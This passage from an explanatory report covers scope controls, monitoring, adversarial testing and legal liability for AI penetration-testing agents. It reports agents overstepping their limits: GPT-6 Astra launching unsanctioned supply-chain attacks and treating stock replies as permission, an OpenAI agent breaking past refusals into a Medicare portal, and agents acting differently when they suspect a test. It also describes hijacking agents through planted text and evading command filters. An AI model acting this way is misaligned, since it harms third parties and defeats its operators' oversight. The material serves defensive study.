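dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, adds a signed authorisation that lists the permitted systems, actions and dates. The harness can narrow this grant during a test but never widen it. He recommends that only the client hold the signing key, because the shared key in his current tool can't prove whether the client or the tester signed.

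NeuroSploit, dos Santos's tool, rejected altered grants and wrong keys and detected expired grants. But when he gave it a main target outside the grant, it scanned the target anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. The software had passed all 312 of its unit tests. Because dos Santos was testing his own product, the failure is more convincing than the successes. A firm could run the same check before each engagement by ordering the agent to attack a forbidden address that the firm owns.

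Strict network limits also block useful work. The agent can't download a new tool or follow a login page to an outside identity service unless someone has approved those sites. The limits don't prevent harm inside the scope, such as a crash of the hospital's own booking site.

### Names, addresses and owners

Contracts often list domain names, while a firewall checks numerical addresses. A name that pointed to the hospital when the harness checked it may point somewhere else a moment later, and attackers can cause this through DNS rebinding. The harness can prevent it by looking up the name once, checking the resulting address and connecting to that same address. It should repeat the check after every redirect. The tests dos Santos proposes also include addresses in unusual notation and overly broad wildcards.

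An address within the permitted scope may still belong to someone other than the client. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, ask whether permission to test "all subdomains" covers one that leads to an outside company's delivery network. Technical checks can't settle that, because the answer depends on who has consented. The firm can ask the client to prove that it controls each domain name by publishing a code there. This check would have caught the mistake in the evaluation where an invented company shared its name with a real web domain, because the evaluators could not have published a code on the real company's site.

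Ownership checks slow the agent when it discovers new servers. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses (2026)* proposes a model that estimates whether each new server is in scope. A server with a score near the middle, such as 0.55, goes to a person. The model always gives the same answer to the same question, but that answer can be wrong. It is safer to use the score to decide which servers to ask the client about first, and to keep the firewall closed until the client answers.

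### Credentials, machines and budgets

If the hospital issues an account that works on one server and expires after an hour, a hijacker gains little by copying the password. But the hospital then has to create and renew many accounts, and a long task may fail when one expires. Limiting access this way probably would have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's live database, because a credential restricted to the test environment could not have reached it. These limits don't apply to passwords that the agent finds on the target, which may be permanent and work on many machines. For those, the firm has to rely on the firewall.

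The agent's own computer should be disposable and hold nothing whose loss would seriously harm the firm. The firm can create a fresh virtual machine for each client, keep the key to the AI service on another system and erase the machine afterwards. A hijacker who gains a shell there won't find other clients' reports or the firm's keys. The isolation can still fail through a flaw in the virtual machine software or through a shared service, which is how OpenAI's agents got online. The firm also has to store its logs elsewhere, because erasing the machine would destroy any evidence on it.

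Limits on time, spending and request rates reduce the damage from an agent that is stuck in a trap or repeating a mistake, but they don't stop a single destructive command. *Agentic Security* recommends enforcing the limits outside the model and reserving 5% to 10% of the budget for the report, so that the client learns which tests the agent didn't finish. The harness has to count requests across all the sub-agents, because eight agents that each stay under a limit can exceed it together.

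### A stop that needs no cooperation

An order to stop is just more text for the model, which may ignore it or never read it. A reliable stop uses another system to cut the machine's network connection, cancel its credentials and shut it down. Some stops should trigger automatically, because people can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

Another way to stop an agent is to have the firewall close every ten minutes unless a separate system renews the permission. An agent that loses contact with its operator then also loses its network access. An opponent can end the test by blocking the renewal, but doing so doesn't give them control of the agent. An authorised tester can accept that risk more easily than a military operator, who may need the agent to keep working when an enemy cuts communications.

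Shutting down the agent does not undo what it has already done. Code may still be running on a target, and a public package may still be spreading. A sudden stop can also leave a half-finished change that breaks a service. The harness should record how to undo each change before the agent makes it, and the firm needs people who can clean up.

### Which actions need a person

The case for asking a person first is strongest when nobody can undo the action.

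| Action | Example | Can someone undo it? | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Scan a port, open a settings file | The system is unchanged, but nobody can recall data that has left it | Allow within scope, but ask before opening patient records |
| Changing | Create an account, edit a booking | Usually, if the harness saved the earlier state | Allow on test data, ask on live data |
| Destroying | Delete records, run an exploit that may crash a server | Only with a good backup, and the outage has still happened | Forbid, or rehearse first and then ask |
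| Contacting people | Email staff, post on a public site | No | Ask every time |

Reading data can also cause harm. If an outside company hosts the model, every patient record the agent opens goes to that company in the next prompt. Some actions can be hard to assign to a row. For example, an SQL injection might display records or erase them. When the effect is unclear, the harness should apply the rule for the most harmful plausible effect.

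A person can't usefully approve every command. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 commands would take more than eight hours to review, and a tired reviewer starts to approve commands without reading them. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 are harmful and a reviewer who sees them all catches 70%, so three get through. Now suppose fixed rules send the reviewer only 40 commands, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, and with more time for each, the reviewer catches 95% of those 9. The rules miss one harmful command and the reviewer misses about 0.45 on average, so about 1.5 get through instead of three. These figures are invented, but they show how reviewing fewer commands can be safer even when the sorting is imperfect.

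An opponent can also attack the reviewer, either with a trap that wears them down by making the agent ask for approval hundreds of times, or with planted text that makes the agent describe a dangerous command as routine. The approval screen should therefore show the exact command and address, taken from the harness, alongside the agent's explanation. A sudden rise in requests is a good reason to pause the test.

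Waiting for approval rarely makes an authorised test less safe, but it can make it less realistic. A hospital may want to know whether its security team can catch an intruder that moves within minutes, and an agent that waits an hour for approval can't test that. The hospital and the testers can instead approve specific actions against named servers in advance, such as logging in with a stolen password and reading one harmless file, so that the agent can work quickly within that list. Criminals and states that use agents against alert defenders face a harder choice about whether to require approval, because the defender may cancel a password while the agent waits.

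### Rehearsing on a copy

Reviewers can't tell by reading an exploit whether it will crash a server. Andreucci and Castiglione's system, Automation-Exploit, tries dangerous exploits on a "digital twin", a working copy of the target, before using them on the real one.

The agent first has to obtain the vulnerable program from the target, for example from an exposed file share. The system identifies the operating system that the program needs and builds a container with matching software libraries. It then sends the same set of test inputs $P$ to the target and the copy, and accepts the copy only if the replies match, apart from small differences in timing:

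$$R_{\text{target}}(p) = R_{\text{twin}}(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in P$$

The agent attacks a copy of the target. After a crash, the system records the processor and memory state, gives it to the model and starts a fresh copy. Once an exploit works reliably, the agent gets one attempt at the real target.

Andreucci and Castiglione tested the system on eight practice targets, three of which had memory-corruption flaws that required a copy. The copies of two purpose-built targets crashed 14 times, nine times in three runs on Linux and five times in two runs on Windows. Each of those five runs included at least one crash, so the same attempts on a live server would have taken it down every time. The copy of the third target, an older public exercise, did not crash in three runs.

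Setting up the copies took 29.5 minutes. Andreucci and Castiglione report this as 2.9% of the total running time, but that total includes the five targets that needed no copy. For the three that did, the share was closer to 8%, which is still little time to spend on avoiding an outage. The experiment had no comparison group without the copy, so it can't show how many crashes a more cautious agent would have caused.

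The method depends on how closely the copy matches the real server. The two may give the same replies to a limited set of inputs but respond differently to an exploit, because the real server may have different data in memory or be handling hundreds of users. The container also shares a kernel with the machine it runs on, so the system can't rehearse attacks on the kernel. Comparing the two servers involves sending malformed input to the live one, which carries a small risk. If the agent can't obtain the program, it can't make a copy.

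None of the test targets had active defences. An intruder in the hospital's network could leave an altered version of the program for the agent to find. If the altered version gave the expected replies but arranged its memory differently, the agent would perfect an exploit that worked on the copy but crashed the real server. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the agent the program directly. The system also ran web and database attacks on the target without rehearsing them, and these can destroy data without crashing anything.

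### Checking each action against written rules

Run-time auditing compares each action with the rules before it takes place. David and colleagues define a set of rules precisely enough for software to apply. In a simplified form with one budget, the monitor admits an action $e$ only if

$$t(e) \in S, \quad e \in A, \quad e \notin F, \quad c(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} c(e_j) \le B, \quad d(e) \subseteq D$$

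Here $t(e)$ is the action's target and $S$ is the scope. $A$ contains the allowed kinds of action and $F$ the forbidden ones. The cost of the new action, $c(e)$, plus the total cost of the $n$ actions already taken can't exceed the budget $B$. The last condition lets the information the action is declared to send, $d(e)$, go only to destinations that $D$ permits for it.

David and colleagues prove that the admitted actions always comply with the rules, even if an opponent controls the model. The record of admitted actions starts empty, which breaks no rule, and the monitor adds an action only if it passes all five checks, so the record complies after every step. A proof-checking program confirmed the core of the argument. The proof assumes that every action reaches the monitor with a correct description, and David and colleagues did not test a working system.

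In one example, a web test is limited to one company's subdomains, two kinds of request and 10,000 requests in total. The agent requests an administrator's page, and the monitor allows it because the destination is in scope. The response redirects the agent to a similar-looking domain, and the monitor blocks the request to that domain. It also blocks an attempt to send the findings to an outside site after a planted instruction hijacks the agent.

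The same method can turn the hospital's one page of rules into limits.

| Clause | Machine-checked limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test only the booking site and the listed internal addresses | Check every destination against a fixed list | A listed address that belongs to a supplier |
| Send only requests that read data to the booking site | Allow only GET and HEAD, the standard web requests for reading | A badly built page that changes data in response to GET |
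| Send no more than 10,000 requests, at most five per second | Count requests from all sub-agents together | One harmful request |
| Work only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Close the firewall and expire the credentials at 5 a.m. | Code left running on a server |
| Send findings only to the hospital's security officer | Fix the report's destination and block all others | Information hidden in a permitted request |
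| Don't copy patient records | Block known record stores and limit the size of downloads | A record in an unexpected file |
| Avoid disruption | None; response times are a substitute | Harm that doesn't slow the site |
| Go no further than needed to prove a flaw | None | Depends on what the client would accept as proof |
| Stop if there are signs of an earlier intruder | None; known signs can trigger an alert | Signs that nobody listed |

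Time windows and per-second limits are easy to program, but they fall outside the part that David and colleagues proved.

"Avoid disruption" can't become an exact rule because disruption depends on the state of the hospital. One request may crash an old server, while thousands may not affect a new one. The firm can choose a measurable substitute, such as stopping the test when the booking site takes more than two seconds to respond. This catches some disruption after it has started, but it won't reveal a changed appointment or a nurse who can't log in. The client should see these substitutes before signing, since the agent will be held to them instead of to "avoid disruption".

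The row on reading data also has a gap that has already appeared in practice. In ScopeBench's helpdesk task, a GET request could trigger the function that changed a ticket's owner. The monitor in David and colleagues' example checks a request's destination and type but not the specific page, so it would have allowed this request. A more detailed rule could block the function, but only if someone knew it was dangerous.

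An AI judge can help with the clauses that have no exact rule. The ScopeBench judge read each run afterwards at an average cost of $0.23, and Caldwell and colleagues found that it caught all 36 violations in the expert's sample. A similar judge could review commands before they run, though this would add delay and some false alarms. Because it would read text from the target, it might be hijacked too, so it should be able to pause the agent but not override the fixed rules.

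Where a monitor runs affects what it can check. A filter on the model's commands may receive only an instruction to run a script, and hijacked agents have used scripts to get around such filters. *ActPlane (2026)* enforces rules in the operating system, where software can track what the script does. Of the 38 rules in its test, 18 involve more than one event. But the operating system can't read the type of a web request inside an encrypted connection, so a rule about GET requests also needs a check before encryption.

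The audit record has to survive a dispute. dos Santos links each entry $r_i$ to the one before it by computing a short code

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

where $H$ is a function that gives a very different result if its input changes at all, and the bars mean that the two inputs are joined. If someone deletes or edits an entry, the later codes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to the client or another outside party. dos Santos's tool links its entries but doesn't yet send codes outside.

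### Proposed standards and the operators who ignore them

The published standards for penetration testing are older than these agents. Andreucci and Castiglione take their definition of penetration testing from a 2008 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2026 proposals that deal with autonomous testing come from researchers and are not binding.

dos Santos proposes that a harness should prove its findings, avoid deleting or inflating uncertain ones, calculate severity from evidence, enforce authorisation and keep a tamper-evident log. He rated five systems from their published designs, and only his own addressed the last two, both partially. He also notes that no shared benchmark exists for such properties. His comparison favours the tool he built to meet his own criteria, but the criteria come with tests that others can run.

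*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and using what they learn to train agents that only defend. This would protect outsiders better than any scope rule if the range is properly isolated, but the laboratory incidents of 2026 showed that isolation can't be taken for granted. It would also rule out the hospital's test, because no range reproduces the hospital's own mistakes. Dos Santos's approach allows that test but exposes the client to more risk.

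Neither proposal restrains criminals, who are likely to adopt only the controls that protect themselves. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attackers who run an open model can remove its safeguards, and can profit even if most attempts fail. Criminals have little reason to ask before running a command that might crash a stranger's server. They do have a reason to use a disposable machine with no secrets on it, since that protects them against defenders who hijack agents or steal their keys.

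## Testing an agent against opponents before trusting it

An agent can do harm even within strict limits, so before signing a contract, the hospital should ask how the firm's agent behaves when someone is working against it. Published scores rarely measure this, since most give the share of practice systems that an agent broke into while nobody responded.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert.

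Such penalties can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, and that the first alert ends the attack. An agent that always finishes the undefended range would now finish with probability

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose a quieter agent finishes the undefended range only 60% of the time, but has a 1% chance of triggering an alert at each step. It would finish with probability

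$$0.6 \times 0.99^{32} \approx 0.43$$

The second agent looks much weaker on the undefended range and does more than twice as well against a security team.

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised capture-the-flag tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches each machine for attacks) and real-time incident response. In July 2026, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts.

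Zero Energy didn't close this gap, and AISI does not appear to have published a result from a range with a responding security team. One likely reason is that human defenders are expensive and improve with practice, so the tenth model tested would face a stronger opponent than the first. An automated defender can behave the same way against every model, though an agent may learn to exploit that predictability.

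### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Contests between automated attackers and defenders are older than language-model agents. In August 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven systems competed without human help. Each system ran programs it had never seen before and had to find their flaws, patch its own copies and exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies.

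For each program in each round, the score was essentially a product of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = A \times S \times E$$

$A$ ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much the system's patches had slowed it down. $S$ was 2 if no rival had exploited the program and 1 otherwise. $E$ rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the system had exploited. If $A$ was 1, no rival had exploited the program, and the system had exploited three of its six rivals, the score was $1 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 3$. If a patch made the program unusable, the score was zero, however many rivals the system had exploited.

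Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round, so a system had to judge whether a flaw was dangerous enough to justify the lost points. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the contest.

An authorised test could use the same scoring. If the firm added up points for findings and subtracted a few for outages, a very capable agent could crash the booking site and still score well. If the firm multiplied the scores instead, a crash would cancel the points for everything the agent found on that server.

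DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used language models but no longer had teams attack each other. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the seven finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. That is good evidence of skill at repair, but not of how the systems would perform against an opponent trying to stop them.

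### Contests between language-model agents

In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran CAI's agents in 23 contests that combined attack and defence. Attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, while defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service available, and to 15.2% when they had to keep out every intruder as well. Under these stricter conditions, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

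Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% under active AI defence, in environments that ranged from company networks to military simulations. These figures come from a press release by a company that sells such defences. The 0% is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the defended services kept working, because a defender could get the same result by disconnecting everything.

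The two results suggest that an attacker's score on an undefended range can fall sharply when a defender responds. They aren't evidence that defenders improved between 2025 and 2026, because they measure different things. Neither figure measures whether the attacking agent kept to its authorised targets.

### Testing whether GPT-6 Astra stays in scope

After its own agents attacked an open-source project in July 2026, AISI built a test for this kind of behaviour. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used it on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that the real target will later install.

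A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and each was run five times, for up to 200 turns. The agent had to solve a difficult hacking exercise. Its instructions listed certain networks as in scope, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The summary didn't mention a supply-chain attack. No real network was reachable, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the reply to every command.

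Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. An attack counted as complete if the agent tried to deliver malicious code to the project, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, were off.

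The true rates may be higher, because many runs ended while the agent was stuck on an earlier step. To open a GitHub account, it had to solve a simulated CAPTCHA (a puzzle to keep out bots) or find a disposable email address. If an agent runs out of turns at that point, it fails to attack without having decided to respect its scope.

For a second comparison, Souly and colleagues used the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. They added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is strong evidence that clear wording helps, and the sentence is easy to add. But 8% of runs still ended in a complete attack, which would be far too many for a firm that relied on wording alone.

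Astra also asked the operator for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs on these ten scenarios, which the older models never did. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automated. A firm could make use of these requests by having the harness pause whenever the agent asks a question, instead of sending a stock reply.

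OpenAI's own tests, which used realistic browsing and office tasks, had the opposite result: Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive or unauthorised actions. Both results can be right, because AISI chose very hard exercises in which the agent had already failed many times. A penetration test is closer to AISI's scenarios than to office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although it included them in the longer system card.

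### What to record besides success

A test against opponents should measure at least five kinds of failure.

| Failure | How to test for it | What would make the agent look too safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | Place servers that the testers own just outside the scope and log every attempt to reach them | Counting only the attempts that get through |
| Damage | Run simulated users throughout, and compare the data before and after | Checking only that the server still answers |
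| Hijackings | Plant text that asks for a harmless action the agent would otherwise never take | Counting agents that never read the text as resistant |
| False reports | Compare each claim with the known flaws and the log of what the agent tested | Checking the reported flaws but not the servers reported as safe |
| Failure to stop | Send a stop order at random moments and count the commands that follow | Sending the order only between tasks |

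The firm should test the agent on an isolated range, first with its network limits on and then with them off. The runs with the limits on measure the whole system the client will get, and the runs with them off show how often the agent would do harm if a limit failed. An agent that tries to leave its scope in one run out of ten is a poor choice, even if the firewall has blocked every attempt so far.

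Tests should include an operator who orders the agent to stop. AISI's simulated operator never refused permission, so the Astra results don't show what the model would have done after a clear "no". The order should sometimes arrive when the agent is one step from its goal, when it has the most reason to continue. The opponent should also plant fake stop orders on the target, which the agent should ignore while still obeying its operator. A test with only genuine orders can't show whether the agent can tell them apart from fake ones.

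### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The firm can therefore rule out only violation rates above about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a firm carries out 200 tests a year, an agent with a 1% violation rate would commit about two violations a year.

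Better evidence gets expensive quickly. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs and cost about $500,000.

A single violation among the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the firm then fixes the cause, it strictly has to restart the count rather than leave that run out, because the fix produces a different agent and the earlier clean runs are only indirect evidence about it.

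The 300 runs also have to be independent, and repeating a scenario may add as little information as the repeated attack texts did in CAI's test. If the firm tests 60 scenarios five times each and the repeats add nothing, the limit rises to about 5%. Adding scenarios usually helps more than adding repeats.

### An opponent who looks for the exception

Even perfectly independent runs give a limit only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 contains a pattern that always makes the agent leave its scope. If each run uses one randomly chosen page, the chance that 300 runs miss the pattern is

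$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

The firm would probably see no violations, and its estimate would be correct for random pages, where the true rate is 0.1%. But an opponent who finds the pattern can put it on every page, raising the rate to 100%.

The firm should hire people to search for failures and give them the advantages a real opponent might have, such as the harness, the model and time to practise. It can then report the effort alongside the result, for example that four specialists with full access failed to hijack the agent in three weeks. This gives the client some idea of how much work an attack would take, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate, because a fifth specialist might succeed on the first day.

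These specialists need new attacks, because Tracebit's cloud range and the scenarios from AISI's July incident can test only for known weaknesses. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, makes a related point about its own method, which relies on past incidents. It says that finding failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

### When the agent suspects a test

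An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a client's network. Suppose it recognises the test in 270 of the 300 clean runs. Only the other 30 are then evidence about real work, and 30 clean runs put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. The firm also can't easily tell which 30 they are. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because Astra reasoned differently from earlier models.

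Awareness of being in a simulation can also make an agent's behaviour look worse. Astra sometimes justified attacking by saying it was in a simulation, and it mentioned simulation more often than the older models did. This may explain part of its higher attack rate, though Souly and colleagues can't say how much.

Astra's talk of simulation may have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause. It wrote that one code must be fake because it had 63 characters, but the code had the correct 64. In single runs it described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the environment as real whatever its doubts, but this didn't reliably stop it from attacking.

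To make the simulation more convincing, AISI gave the model running it tools for details it had been getting wrong, and let it rewind a run when Astra noticed a mistake. A testing firm can go further by using its own real machines, with ordinary software and without the tidy names that mark a practice range. It can keep recording the same failures during paid work, when the agent would be right to think the target is real. Those records come too late to protect the first clients, so early contracts should have a narrow scope and a person watching.

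## Law, liability and oversight

Testing and network limits lower the chance that an agent attacks a stranger's computer, but some agents will still do it, and courts and regulators will have to decide who is responsible for the damage. Most computer-crime laws predate such agents by decades and make guilt depend on whether the access was authorised and on what a person knew or intended. An agent that picks its own targets can enter a system without authorisation even though nobody meant it to.

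### Authorisation and intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money had not broken the CFAA, because he had permission to use the database and his bad purpose didn't change that. Under this ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

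The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can make a file off limits or whether a technical barrier is required. If the hospital testers' rules of engagement forbid opening patient folders on a server that the agent may otherwise test, but the server doesn't block access to them, it is unclear whether opening one would be a crime or only a breach of contract.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. They don't need a particular computer in mind, so the offence covers a criminal who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, so a hospital can't authorise an attack on its supplier's server. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. The person must know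 that the act is unauthorised, but recklessness about the impairment is enough.

Suppose the firm's agent misreads an address and copies files from the wrong company. The access is unauthorised in both countries, but the firm's staff meant to enter only the hospital's systems, so they lack the intent or knowledge that the main access offences require. This part of the law is fairly settled. Prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind in a person or a company, and neither Act treats software as a possible defendant.

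It is less clear whether an agent's own reasoning could supply that state of mind. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. If an employee had written that and carried on, a US court could treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. No court appears to have done this with a model.

A prosecutor could instead focus on what the people knew. US courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A firm that has watched its agent leave its authorized scope ten times and runs it again on an open network is therefore at greater legal risk than it was after the first accident. The firm could reply that knowing of a risk is not the same as knowing that the agent would break in.

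The obvious person to charge when an agent is hijacked is the hijacker. US law punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves, and planting text that makes an agent attack a hospital fits the UK offence of causing a computer to act. The firm running the agent is also a victim, but if it discovers the hijacking and lets the agent continue, it loses the defence that it didn't know.

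### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how an agent can break into a government system without anyone clearly committing a crime. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get unpublished data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

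OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent, without an account or password, had sent instructions through the public reporting page and made the server carry them out. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These refusals are legally relevant. Anyone may request statistics from a public portal, but they may not run commands on its server, so the access was almost certainly unauthorised. However, Australia's main access offence also requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

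OpenAI probably committed no offence under current law, according to the broadcaster ABC, cited in Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026). No authority appears to have settled the question. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

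The delay in telling the victim caused as much anger as the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, and it used an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

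OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that they also acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify a victim.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but kept the review's findings secret. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says this would apply to a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Such an offence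 would close the gap left by laws that require intent, because a prosecutor would have to prove poor precautions instead.

As of December 2026, the government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 for a new regulator that could fine companies and evaluate their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told *The Guardian* that fines won't deter very rich companies and that their executives should face criminal charges. But harsh penalties could make a company less willing to search its old records for breaches that nobody else has noticed. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce that problem.

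### Who pays for the damage

A victim can sue without proving a crime. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. US courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution, $B$, with the loss it would have prevented on average. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)L$$

where $L$ is the loss and the precaution lowers its probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Suppose a separate firewall costs $2,000 per test and cuts the chance of a $1 million intrusion at an outside company from 1% to 0.1%. It prevents $9,000 of loss on average, so a firm that goes without it looks negligent. After the disclosures of 2026, a firm would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving its scope. The victim may still lose, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely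 financial losses.

No court appears to have divided responsibility for a hacking agent among the people who built, ran and hired it. The table shows how ordinary principles of fault would probably apply.

| Party | If the agent strays by error | If someone hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the testing firm) | Most exposed, because it chose the agent's access and limits | Exposed if it skipped ordinary protections |
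| Client | Exposed if it listed systems that it had no right to offer | Exposed if it knew of an intruder and didn't warn the firm |
| Harness maker | Exposed if a promised scope control didn't work | Exposed if it knew of a flaw and left it unrepaired |
| Model developer | Hard to hold liable unless it was running the agent itself | Hard to hold liable unless it overstated the model's resistance |
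| Hijacker | Not involved | Fully liable, if anyone can find them |

The CFAA lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so a lack of intent defeats many civil claims too. It also bars suits under the Act for negligent software design, which protects harness makers and model developers. The EU's new product liability rules are stricter. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of negligence. They compensate individuals for harm caused by defects, but exempt free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a business. A patient injured because a defective agent disabled a hospital system might have a claim, but the hospital would have to use other law to recover its own losses.

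Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should change. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should hold the people who make and use AI to objective standards of behaviour rather than look for intent in the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues propose placing legal duties on the agents themselves and having designers build them to refuse illegal actions. That proposal helps more when an agent has correctly identified an action as out of scope than when it has misread an address or mistaken a real company for a simulation.

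A contract can divide losses between the firm and the hospital. The hospital usually promises that it has the right to authorise the test, and the firm usually caps its liability. These terms don't bind an outside company that the agent attacks. The contract should also cover hijacking through the hospital's own network, because the firm could reasonably blame the hospital for letting an intruder plant the text, and the hospital could reasonably blame the firm for bringing an agent that obeyed it.

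Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. In January 2026, Verisk, a US company that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck's insurers cited a war exclusion and refused to pay, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Before paying, an insurer might therefore want to know whether a criminal or a foreign intelligence service hijacked an agent, which the fingerprint of the agent's software wouldn't establish.

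### Striking back with planted text

Defenders face the same laws when they use planted text against an attacker. Under the CFAA, anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation commits an offence, even if they never enter the other machine. Text written to make an agent delete its operator's files fits this wording closely. If the text opens a shell, as in Mantis's active mode, using that shell is also unauthorised access.

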